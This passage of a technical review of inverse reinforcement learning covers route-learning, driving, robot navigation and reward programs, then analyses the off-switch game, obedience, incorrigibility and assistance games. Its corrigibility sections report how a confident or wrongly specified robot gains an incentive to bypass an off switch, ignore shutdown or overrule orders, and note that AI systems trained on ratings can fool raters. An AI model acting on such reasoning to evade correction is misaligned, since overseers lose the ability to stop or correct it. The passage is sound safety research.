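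The main score was the share of trips on which the recommended route matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, always recommending the fastest route scored 38.9 per cent. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8 per cent, and the learned reward reached 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent over the hand-tuned version. Rawat and Rust quote an improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in global route quality, but the upper figure comes from mopeds and scooters in the test cities, because the researchers had no worldwide data for those vehicles. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

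### Where the gain came from

The researchers also compared different forms of reward in nine cities. With the same planning method throughout, the scores for driving were as follows.

| Reward | Learned parameters (worldwide model) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | none | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
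| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate number for every link | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% |

The compact reward in the third row beats the hand-tuned penalties by 2.8 percentage points. Most of the total gain appears only when every link in the road network gets its own number, and that reward is not compact, with 360 million parameters. The choice of IRL method mattered much less. With the largest reward, the new method beat maximum entropy by only 0.2 points.

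Some of the separate numbers correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a useful road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the learned reward cancelled the penalty for using it. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts ran across it, and the learned reward steered routes away from it. These corrections improve the recommendations, but they record facts about two roads, and we learn little from them about what drivers value.

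The learned rewards matched drivers' routes less well when tested outside the region they came from. The study therefore supports the claim that rewards carry over to new situations in a narrower sense than Gammelli and colleagues' example suggests, because the learned reward works for new journeys on the same roads. Hand design was also still needed, since every learned model started from the hand-tuned penalties and adjusted them.

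### Why Google learned a reward and not a policy

A route-finding policy has to give the right turn at every segment for every possible destination. If each of the 200 million segments offered three turns, a full reward table would need 600 million entries and a full policy table about $1.2\times10^{17}$. A neural network could store the policy in less space, but Google would have to run it at every junction of every route while the user waited.

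With a learned reward, Google can calculate the penalty for each road link in advance, store it in a database and answer each request with a fast graph search. The stored penalties work for any destination, because changing the destination only changes where they stop. Barnes and colleagues judged that a learned policy would require too much computation in many such online settings.

This is a good reason to prefer a reward for online routing, but it concerns the resources needed to answer requests, not accuracy. The study's baselines were all hand-designed rewards or other IRL methods, so the accuracy figures don't show that a learned reward predicts routes better than a policy that copies drivers directly.

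The score also measures agreement with the routes drivers took, which may not have been the best ones for them. If a driver missed a turn or took a familiar road out of habit, the recommendation scores a point for doing the same. The researchers accept that, even after careful filtering, the reward will include some things that travellers don't really want. The trips also come from people who were using navigation. The app was presumably recommending routes to them at the time, so part of the agreement may be with Google's own earlier advice.

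Arora and Doshi describe a more relevant measure, which is how much value a person would lose, judged by her true reward, if the learner's policy replaced her own. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation where they chose the reward themselves, but nobody knows a real driver's true reward. Google could instead give groups of users different routes and compare how long they took or how often they abandoned the directions. Outsiders cannot run their own checks on the original trips because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing them.

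### Cars among human drivers

The helicopter and taxi projects showed early on that a learned reward can control a machine and predict a person's choices. The Google researchers considered ranking a handful of candidate routes, an approach they trace to the taxi work, but rejected it because the route the driver took was often not among the candidates.

Research on self-driving cars has continued both uses. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes models that learn different rewards for different driving styles or traffic scenarios, and others that separate a driver's broad intention from her exact path. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* uses adversarial IRL to train simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic. During training, it adds random noise to the recorded actions so that the discriminator doesn't distinguish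 too sharply between real and simulated driving. It then runs the learned policy to predict what human drivers will do.

A car that only forecasts other people's paths may wait a long time for a gap. In 2016 Sadigh and colleagues had a car plan with a learned model of a human driver, which predicted how she would respond to the car's own movements. If the model predicts that she will brake when the car edges into her lane, the car can plan to use the gap that her braking would open. A policy that copies typical merging may produce the same manoeuvre, but the car can't use it to predict how she would respond to a different one.

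Other researchers use the inferred reward for control. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a model on recordings of a human driver, which include the driver's control inputs, the intended route, and lidar and radar maps of the surroundings. The model then runs inside a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short distance ahead and is meant to manoeuvre the car as the human driver would.

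The compactness argument is easiest to see in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its method separates what drivers have in common from what varies between driving cultures:

$$Q(s,a)=w\cdot\Psi(s,a)$$

Here $\Psi(s,a)$ lists the feature totals to expect after taking action $a$, much like the feature expectations in Abbeel and Ng's method. The method learns this shared part, called the driving archetype, from a driving dataset. The twelve entries of the vector $w$ describe how drivers in one culture weigh those features. Adapting the car to a new country only requires relearning these twelve weights, which should take far less data than learning to drive there from scratch.

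The saving depends on the assumption that drivers in different countries differ mainly in how they weight the same features. If a flash of the headlights means "after you" in one country and "get out of my way" in another, new weights won't help unless the features already distinguish the two meanings.

In most of this research, success means resembling a human driver. That is enough for predicting what human drivers will do but a weaker test for controlling a car, since passengers may not want a car that drives the way they do.

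### Robots among pedestrians

People walking past each other in a corridor follow rules they rarely state. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues argue in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that hand-written rules can't cover every combination of people, robots and surroundings. Their method learns a map that scores each part of the scene based on the layout and the paths of people nearby. The robot uses this map to sample a path, which a separate controller then follows.

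The researchers tested the method in a photo-realistic simulation in which a robot and a person meet at a narrow crossing. From a few demonstrations, the robot learned to give way and avoid the deadlock in which each blocks the other, without anyone writing a rule for yielding. They compared the learned robot with ORCA, a popular algorithm for moving through crowds, and with a robot that follows a hand-written yielding rule. Since the scene involved one person and one kind of encounter, it provides little evidence about how the method would work in a busy station.

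A competing approach learns the robot's path directly from recorded human behaviour. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with a learned representation of the surrounding crowd. It acknowledges that IRL can capture complex behaviour but objects that it is demanding to train. A robot that only imitates ordinary walking may not benefit enough from a learned reward to justify that training. The reward is more useful if the robot has its own errand or is much wider than the people it learned from.

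### One reward for many boxes

A reward that a neural network learns from camera images of a red box being opened may not work when the box is blue, even though the task is the same. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by learning the reward as a short computer program, from as few as five demonstrations.

Their system first tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, and expresses their positions relative to the object. A language model then writes a program that turns these positions into a progress score $\phi$, and a numerical search tunes the program's thresholds and weights. The language model sees how well each program did and revises it. A program does well if it recognises the stages of the task and if its score rises steadily during a successful demonstration. The robot then practises with the reward

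$$r'=r+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

where $r$ is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Adding a difference of this form speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The full method also adds bonuses for milestones, in the same form, so that a robot that drops the object at the last moment keeps some credit for having lifted it.

The formula also shows that this differs from IRL in the usual sense, because someone has to supply the goal through $r$ and the demonstrations teach the robot only what progress looks like. Xu and colleagues describe IRL as a classical approach that often needs predefined features, strong assumptions or many demonstrations. Their experiments are still a useful test of whether a learned reward works in conditions different from those in which the robot learned it.

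After 20 minutes of practice with the new learned reward, a real Franka robot arm opened a box in 20 out of 20 attempts and put a peg into a tight hole in 20 out of 20. With a rival learned reward it succeeded 8 and 5 times, and with the success signal alone it never succeeded. The arm trained with the rival reward caught up on both tasks within 40 minutes. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder. After an hour, the arm succeeded in 9 out of 20 attempts with the new reward and in none with either of the other two.

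The researchers then changed the box task and reused the same reward without retraining it. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts after 30 minutes of practice.

| Change | Success signal alone | Rival learned reward | Program reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Position shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 |
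| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

This is good evidence that a reward can carry over to new conditions, at least for boxes with the same kind of hinge. The robot still had to practise for half an hour in each case, because the reward scored its movements but didn't specify how to move. That is acceptable with a box on a laboratory bench, but not around pedestrians, because the robot could hit them while it practises.

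The experiments don't show how a robot that simply copied the demonstrations would have done, because the baselines were other rewards and the policies also started from demonstrations, five for each of the easier tasks and twenty for the bulb. In the simulated experiments, the researchers compared how the learned reward ranked attempts with how a hand-written reward ranked them. The demonstrations there came from a scripted controller, which is much more consistent than a person, and this probably makes the reward easier to learn.

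One of their simulated tests compared the compact reward program with a neural network. The network's scores followed progress through the task slightly better, but they were worse at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. Their correlation with the correct ranking was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

### Large-scale imitation

The main alternative to learned rewards is copying human demonstrations on a much larger scale. Gammelli and colleagues describe a recent shift towards models that go directly from sensor readings to actions. Prominent examples are vision-language-action models, which take in images and written instructions and produce a robot's movements. Developers train these largely on recorded demonstrations, so they are essentially behavioural cloning with far more data and much larger networks. This approach has largely displaced IRL for general-purpose robots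 that handle objects.

The classic objection to cloning is that mistakes accumulate. A small error can take the robot into a situation its demonstrator never faced, where another error is more likely. Suppose a cloned driver has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong turn on each road segment and never finds its way back. On average, it will spend about half a segment off course on a route of 10 segments and about 37 segments off course on a route of 100. Barnes and colleagues cite Ross and Bagnell's result that a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of the length of the task. A robot that plans with a reward would instead find a new route from wherever it ended up.

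Engineers can reduce the problem without learning a reward. In DAGGER, the robot acts on its current policy, an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the robot trains again on the enlarged dataset. In other methods, the robot asks the expert for help when it is unsure. Very large datasets also help because they leave fewer situations unfamiliar. These remedies make the objection much weaker than it was when IRL researchers first relied on it.

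IRL has its own practical problems. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists two important challenges: it needs a lot of data, and its models are difficult to interpret. A weighted sum of twelve features is easy to inspect, but a neural network that outputs a reward is about as hard to interpret as one that outputs an action. Learned rewards can also need a lot of data. According to Xu and colleagues, one recent reward model required more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding T-shirts.

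Unlike a cloned policy, a learned reward gives a robot a way to compare actions that nobody demonstrated. This lets a navigation system plan routes to new destinations, a robot arm improve through practice, and a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's look for its own way to do a task. How useful these abilities are depends on whether the robot has a good enough model to plan with or somewhere safe to practise. A robot that has neither and mostly repeats familiar tasks will probably do better by copying.

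The two approaches can also work together. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods that score recorded demonstrations with a reward, keep the best ones and clone only those. If nobody has written a reward for the task, a learned one could do the scoring, so a robot could copy from a large collection of uneven quality without copying the worst demonstrations. This works only if the learned reward gives bad demonstrations low scores, which is difficult if the reward was learned from the same collection.

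## The case that a robot unsure of its goal is safer

A learned reward may be wrong, and a robot that treats it as certain will pursue it anyway. Stuart Russell argues that robots should stay uncertain about what they have learned, because a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

### Russell's argument

Russell considers a fixed objective dangerous in a very capable machine, because almost any objective gives it a reason to stay switched on. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee robot with no survival instinct would still have a reason to disable its off switch once it worked out that it delivers less coffee when it is off.

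Russell instead proposes three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The robot doesn't need to share a person's tastes. If it infers that she likes coffee in the morning, it should bring her some, not want coffee itself. It can also learn from behaviour other than demonstrations. When she reaches for the off switch, she gives the robot evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want.

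Uncertainty alone would not change what the robot does. In an ordinary MDP, a robot that is unsure which of several rewards is right behaves exactly as if it were certain of their average. The Bayesian robot in the rug room did this when it planned with an average penalty of 3.68. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, points out that this is true only if the robot can't learn more about the reward. If a person can still correct it, the robot may do better to wait and see whether she does.

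### A game for two players

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. An assistance game drops this assumption and treats the person and the robot as two players with the same reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as an MDP with a separate set of actions for each player and a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. At the start, chance picks a state $s_1$ and a goal $\theta$ from a known distribution. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, the state changes, and both receive the reward $r(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)$. Together they try to maximise

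$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,r(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The person's policy $\pi_H$ depends on the state and the goal, while the robot's policy $\pi_R$ depends on everything that has happened so far, because that is its only evidence about the goal. Fern and colleagues (2014) called such problems hidden-goal MDPs, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called them cooperative IRL in a separate 2016 paper.

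Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach, because she benefits when the robot understands her. She may choose an action because it is easy to interpret, even if it is slightly worse for her in other ways. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018) that taking this communication into account can make learning much faster.

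The robot has a reason to ask questions. Suppose the Bayesian robot from the rug room faces a three-step detour and still assigns probability 0.16 to the crossing penalty $w$ being 2 rather than 4. Without asking, it takes the detour. If it asks and learns that $w$ is 2, it can cross instead, for a penalty equal to two steps, which saves one step. Asking saves $0.16\times 1=0.16$ steps on average, which is probably not worth interrupting her for. If the robot will make the same trip every day for a year, the expected saving is about 58 steps, and the question is worth asking.

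Laidlaw and colleagues also see an advantage for assistance games over RLHF, because a machine that learns from people's ratings can gain by making bad work look good to the rater. In an assistance game the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the machine gains nothing by fooling her. This protection requires the machine and the person to share the same reward. In one experiment the researchers trained an assistant only on the reward from its own actions, and they warned that this could give it a reason to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

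### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game about control has one decision for each player. Suppose a robot finds a stack of papers on a desk and considers throwing it out. Throwing it out is worth +4 to the owner if the papers are rubbish and −5 if she needs them. The robot puts the probability that they are rubbish at 0.6. It can throw them out at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

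Throwing the papers out immediately is worth $0.6\times4-0.4\times5=0.4$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth $0.6\times4=2.4$, because she stops the robot whenever the papers matter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. However, it must believe that she is making a choice. If a faulty plug cut the power half the time regardless of what the papers were, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to bypass the plug.

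People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\times4(1-\varepsilon)-0.4\times5\varepsilon=2.4-4.4\varepsilon$$

This is greater than 0.4 when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.45, so the robot should defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than chance.

Now suppose the robot has watched her clear her desk for a month, and its probability that papers of this kind are rubbish has risen to 0.95.

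| | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out at once | 0.4 | 3.55 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | $2.4-4.4\varepsilon$ | $3.8-4.05\varepsilon$ |
| Deferring is best if $\varepsilon$ is below about | 0.45 | 0.06 |

A robot that would have waited for an owner who errs one time in ten now has a reason to act without her, because it has become more confident, even though she is no less reliable. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell also concluded that people should expect a robot that keeps learning to lose its incentive to accept their control.

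Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

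$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with $\sigma^2$ is the benefit of her judgement, which is large when the robot is very unsure and she is good at telling helpful actions from harmful ones. The term with $|\mu|$ is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random.

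In their examples of human error, the person is Boltzmann-rational, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the case of the papers, whether the confident robot defers to the owner then depends on how it models her mistakes. With $\beta=1$, she would wrongly save rubbish about 2 per cent of the time, and the robot would still defer. With $\beta=0.5$, her error rate would be about 12 per cent, and the robot would go ahead without her.

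In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it permanently unsure. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also leaves out other ways the robot could learn what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. The robot in the example could lock the door and read the papers before deciding.

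### False alarms and single estimates

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and Boltzmann-rational people. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers. Three describe the action: the probability $p^+$ that it is good, its average value $e^+$ if it is good, and its average value $e^-$ if it is bad. The other two are the probabilities $q^+$ and $q^-$ that the person decides correctly in each case. With $p^-=1-p^+$, deferring is worth

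$$p^+q^+e^++p^-(1-q^-)e^-$$

This is the version in their proof; the theorem as printed has $q^-$ in place of $1-q^-$.

When a robot is confident, its gain from deferring depends more on how rarely the owner stops good actions than on how often she catches bad ones. If the papers are rubbish with probability 0.95, the gain is $0.25q^--3.8(1-q^+)$. If the owner never stops a good action, the robot should wait for her even if she catches only one bad action in ten. If she catches every bad action but also stops 7 per cent of the good ones, it should go ahead without her. This is a problem for safety, because cautious supervisors probably raise more false alarms, and a confident robot has the most reason to bypass them.

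Benavoli and colleagues object that this model represents an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. With only two options, this objection is weak, because anyone who chooses wrongly chooses the worse one. Their more serious objection is that the robot in the 2017 analysis never learns the person's preferences, so the model leaves out much of Russell's proposal.

In their own version, the person first sends the robot comparisons between options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate her utility and how uncertain that estimate is, then decides whether to make a new recipe, leave things as they are or let her decide. If she never errs, the robot can't lose by deferring. If she sometimes errs, it will defer only if it is uncertain, and even then not always. If answering also takes up her time, a robot that is certain of her preferences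 won't defer even when she never errs, because the question would waste that time.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons and calculated its beliefs in four ways. Three of the methods kept track of uncertainty, and all three led the robot to defer in some cases, with fairly small differences between them. When the robot kept only its single best estimate, it never deferred, as their theorem had implied. This matters in practice because guided cost learning and adversarial IRL normally produce a single reward, so a robot that relied on either would lack the uncertainty that Russell's argument requires.

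This analysis assumes that the robot's prior is common knowledge, so the robot starts with a correct picture of how people's tastes vary. The researchers think this is unlikely in real applications.

### When the robot thinks an order is a mistake

Switching off is only one of the orders a person might give a robot. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot uses IRL to learn from these orders how much weight she gives to various features, and decides each time whether to obey.

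A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model is correct, acting on its estimate of what the person wants works at least as well on average as obeying her. Over time, the robot learns to follow her orders only when they call for the best available action. It eventually gains more from overruling someone who makes more mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

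The result changes if the robot's reward leaves out a feature that matters to the person. Suppose the reward counts only steps and rug crossings, and a person orders the robot to walk around a patch of bare floor that she has just mopped. If steps always count against a route, no penalty for rugs can make this detour worthwhile. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and walks across the wet floor.

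In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient at first and didn't stop them from eventually reaching the best possible performance. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question. It then takes each order separately, finds the weights that best explain it, and checks whether the order would be the best action under those weights. If too many orders fail this check, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

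### The objection from a wrong prior

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines how this problem affects shutdown. (CIRL is cooperative IRL, and an incorrigible robot resists correction.) A shutdown command affects a robot in an assistance game only through what the robot learns from it about the reward. If a programmer has made a mistake in the set of rewards the robot considers, the robot may learn nothing from the command and carry on. People want an off switch largely because programmers make mistakes, so the argument from uncertainty may fail in the cases where they need the switch.

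In the example of the papers on the desk, a robot can lose a lot this way. Suppose the owner errs one time in ten, and the robot, which has no feature for handwritten notes, puts the probability that the papers are rubbish at 0.95 when it is really 0.6. The robot calculates that it gains about 0.16 by acting without her, but it actually loses 1.56, about ten times as much.

A robot with accurate knowledge, like the car with the toddler, has no need to defer. But a robot that is confidently wrong would make the same calculation, and its owner may not be able to tell which kind she has.

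Another reply is to choose the prior more carefully. Extra features help, and Benavoli and colleagues propose, as future work, looking for priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high. But the designer would have to anticipate roughly what the robot might be missing, which is the difficulty that led people to have robots learn rewards.

Hadfield-Menell answered in the interview that people want an off switch because they doubt they can explain everything they care about. A robot that knows only some of their concerns should therefore give more weight to listening to them than to its own estimates. This is sensible advice, but in giving it he concedes much of Carey's point. The robot's deference would now come partly from a rule its designers imposed, whereas Russell's argument was meant to make deference follow from the robot's own reasoning. Carey wanted robots to obey shutdown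 commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works correctly, rather than that the whole prior is correct.

Such a rule also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell's example of an assistant that deferred too much is Clippy, the animated paperclip that kept offering to help Microsoft Word users. Clippy always went away when told to, but users still found it very annoying. He considered this a mild failure compared with a dangerous machine, but he expected companies to respond to customers who dislike constant questions. A machine that takes correction from everybody is also open to abuse. When Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter messages, a group of users set out to radicalise it and succeeded.

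### A robot that expects to be taught

A person can lose control of a robot even when the robot has the right features and the right list of goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each player will add one. The person has one of two shapes in mind. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives the first shape a probability of only 0.25.

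Suppose she wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot interprets this as the move of someone building alone. Anyone building the first shape would have to place a block there, while someone building the second could equally well have started on top. The probability of the first shape therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.25\times1}{0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5}=0.4$$

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes sure she wants the second shape, so she can't get the first shape whatever she does. The same happens whenever the robot's prior for the first shape is below one third, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

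Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that she chooses her move partly to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she would put her block on top to remove all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain of this, however unlikely it had thought the first shape, as long as it hadn't ruled it out. Signalling the second shape takes her no extra effort, since she can build it in either order.

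The researchers' procedure finds the best joint strategy only in games where every goal has a clear signal that doesn't lower the reward. It also relies on very rational players, and the paper reports no tests with human participants. A careless person who wants the second shape may put her block at the side first, and a robot that treats this as a deliberate signal will then finish the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still leaves her with more control, because it responds more strongly to what she does. That is plausible if she knows how the robot will respond, but a first-time user may not.

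### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier work had solved assistance games only when there were fewer than twenty possible goals. The robot has to plan for every goal a person might have and everything she might do next, and the computation quickly becomes too much. Laidlaw and colleagues tackled a much larger game based on the block-building video game Minecraft. A person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each location can hold one of ten block types (including air), and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Every correct change earns a point and every incorrect change loses one.

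A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, which taught it to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to help. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.

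The assistant trained with a simulated person. The researchers based this simulation on 18 building sessions with five real people, and combined imitation of their actions with planning towards the goal. Simulated people that only maximised the reward built much faster than real people and were a poor guide to what real people would do.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared three assistants. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what the person would do, and acted when it was confident. Another began with the same training and then learned to imitate a human expert who was helping people build. The third used AssistanceZero. They tested each assistant with the simulated person on 1,000 houses.

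| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested the method with people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

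The participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but Russell's argument gives us reason to expect it from a robot that treats a correction as evidence.

The comparison with imitation is less conclusive than it appears from the figures. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, whereas companies that train robots by imitation use far more data. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with a full version of RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task.

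The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior suited the task well. The study didn't test the situation that worries Carey, in which a person wants something that the assistant's prior makes very unlikely. If someone had set out to build a bridge, the assistant might have mistaken the first few blocks for the start of a house.

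## The objection that behaviour does not determine what people want

Critics of IRL object that very different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well, however long a robot watches. A robot that has watched its owner make a thousand trips past a rug will be less unsure how much the owner minds crossing it than one that has watched ten, but more data does not reduce every kind of uncertainty. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would single it out.

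Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to every reward in a task that never ends, doesn't change how policies rank. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), call this ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. They call the rest experimental, because it comes from observing the person in too few environments.

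### Hidden deposits

Take any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]-h(s)$$

Adding a term of this form is called reward shaping. Xu and colleagues used it to speed up a robot arm's practice without changing which policy is best. This property is a problem for someone trying to infer a reward, because observing the best policy can't reveal whether the reward includes such a term.

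Suppose a person can reach a goal through room A or room B. Getting to A has a reward of −1, getting to B has a reward of −2, and the second leg has a reward of 0 from either room. There is no discounting. Let $h(A)=-5$ and $h=0$ everywhere else.

| | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | −1 | −6 |
| A to goal | 0 | +5 |
| Whole route through A | −1 | −1 |
| Start to B | −2 | −2 |
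| B to goal | 0 | 0 |
| Whole route through B | −2 | −2 |

The altered reward describes someone who pays a deposit of 5 on entering room A and always gets it back on leaving, so the deposit has no effect on her route. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ goes through A on 73 per cent of trips under either reward, so a robot couldn't work out which reward she has even from a million recorded trips.

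If the task instead ends as soon as she reaches A or B, A is still better under the true reward, scoring −1 to B's −2. Under the altered reward, the deposit is not refunded, so B is better, scoring −2 to A's −6. A robot that had learned the altered reward would go to the wrong room. If it used that reward to predict her movements, it would give her a 2 per cent chance of choosing A, when the real chance is still 73 per cent.

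The cancellation also works in long tasks with discounting. Over a whole sequence of states, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big)=-h(s_0)$$

which depends only on where the person started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy leaves undetermined about the reward under the choice model behind maximum causal entropy IRL. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy together with those values. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 300 independent constraints on them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free.

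If all the values are set to zero and $\beta=1$, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. As Rawat and Rust point out, this reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is useless as an account of what she wants because it only restates that she likes doing what she often does.

### Watching people somewhere else

The deposit matters when the task ends early, so a robot could watch her do the shorter task. If she still chose A on 73 per cent of trips, the robot could rule out a deposit of 5 on room A alone. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two people have the same reward and act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together identify the reward up to a constant.

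Two settings may not be "sufficiently different" to identify the reward. Suppose both rooms charge a deposit of 5. In the task that ends early, A is then worth −6 and B is worth −7, so she chooses A exactly as often as she would without deposits. The robot has watched her in two settings and still can't exclude this reward. It would need a third, such as one in which she could also finish by a route that avoids both rooms. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition: the reward is identifiable if no non-trivial pair of shaping functions, one for each environment, leads to the same altered reward in both.

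The two settings can also differ in how far ahead people look. A second person with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5 would value a refund of 5 one step later at only 2.5. Under the altered reward, the route through A would then come to −3.5, and she would take it on 18 per cent of trips, compared with 73 per cent without the deposit. A few dozen trips should be enough to tell these rates apart. If her discount factor were 0.99, the rates would be 72.1 and 73.1 per cent, and the robot would need something like 8,000 trips. Cao and colleagues' proof works by solving a set of linear equations, and they warn that when the two settings are too alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

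A known deadline can also help, because a person's choices just before it depend less on future rewards and so reveal more about immediate ones. Cao and colleagues show that observing how her choices change as time runs out can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same throughout, the robot knows what she gets at the end, and her possible paths are varied enough.

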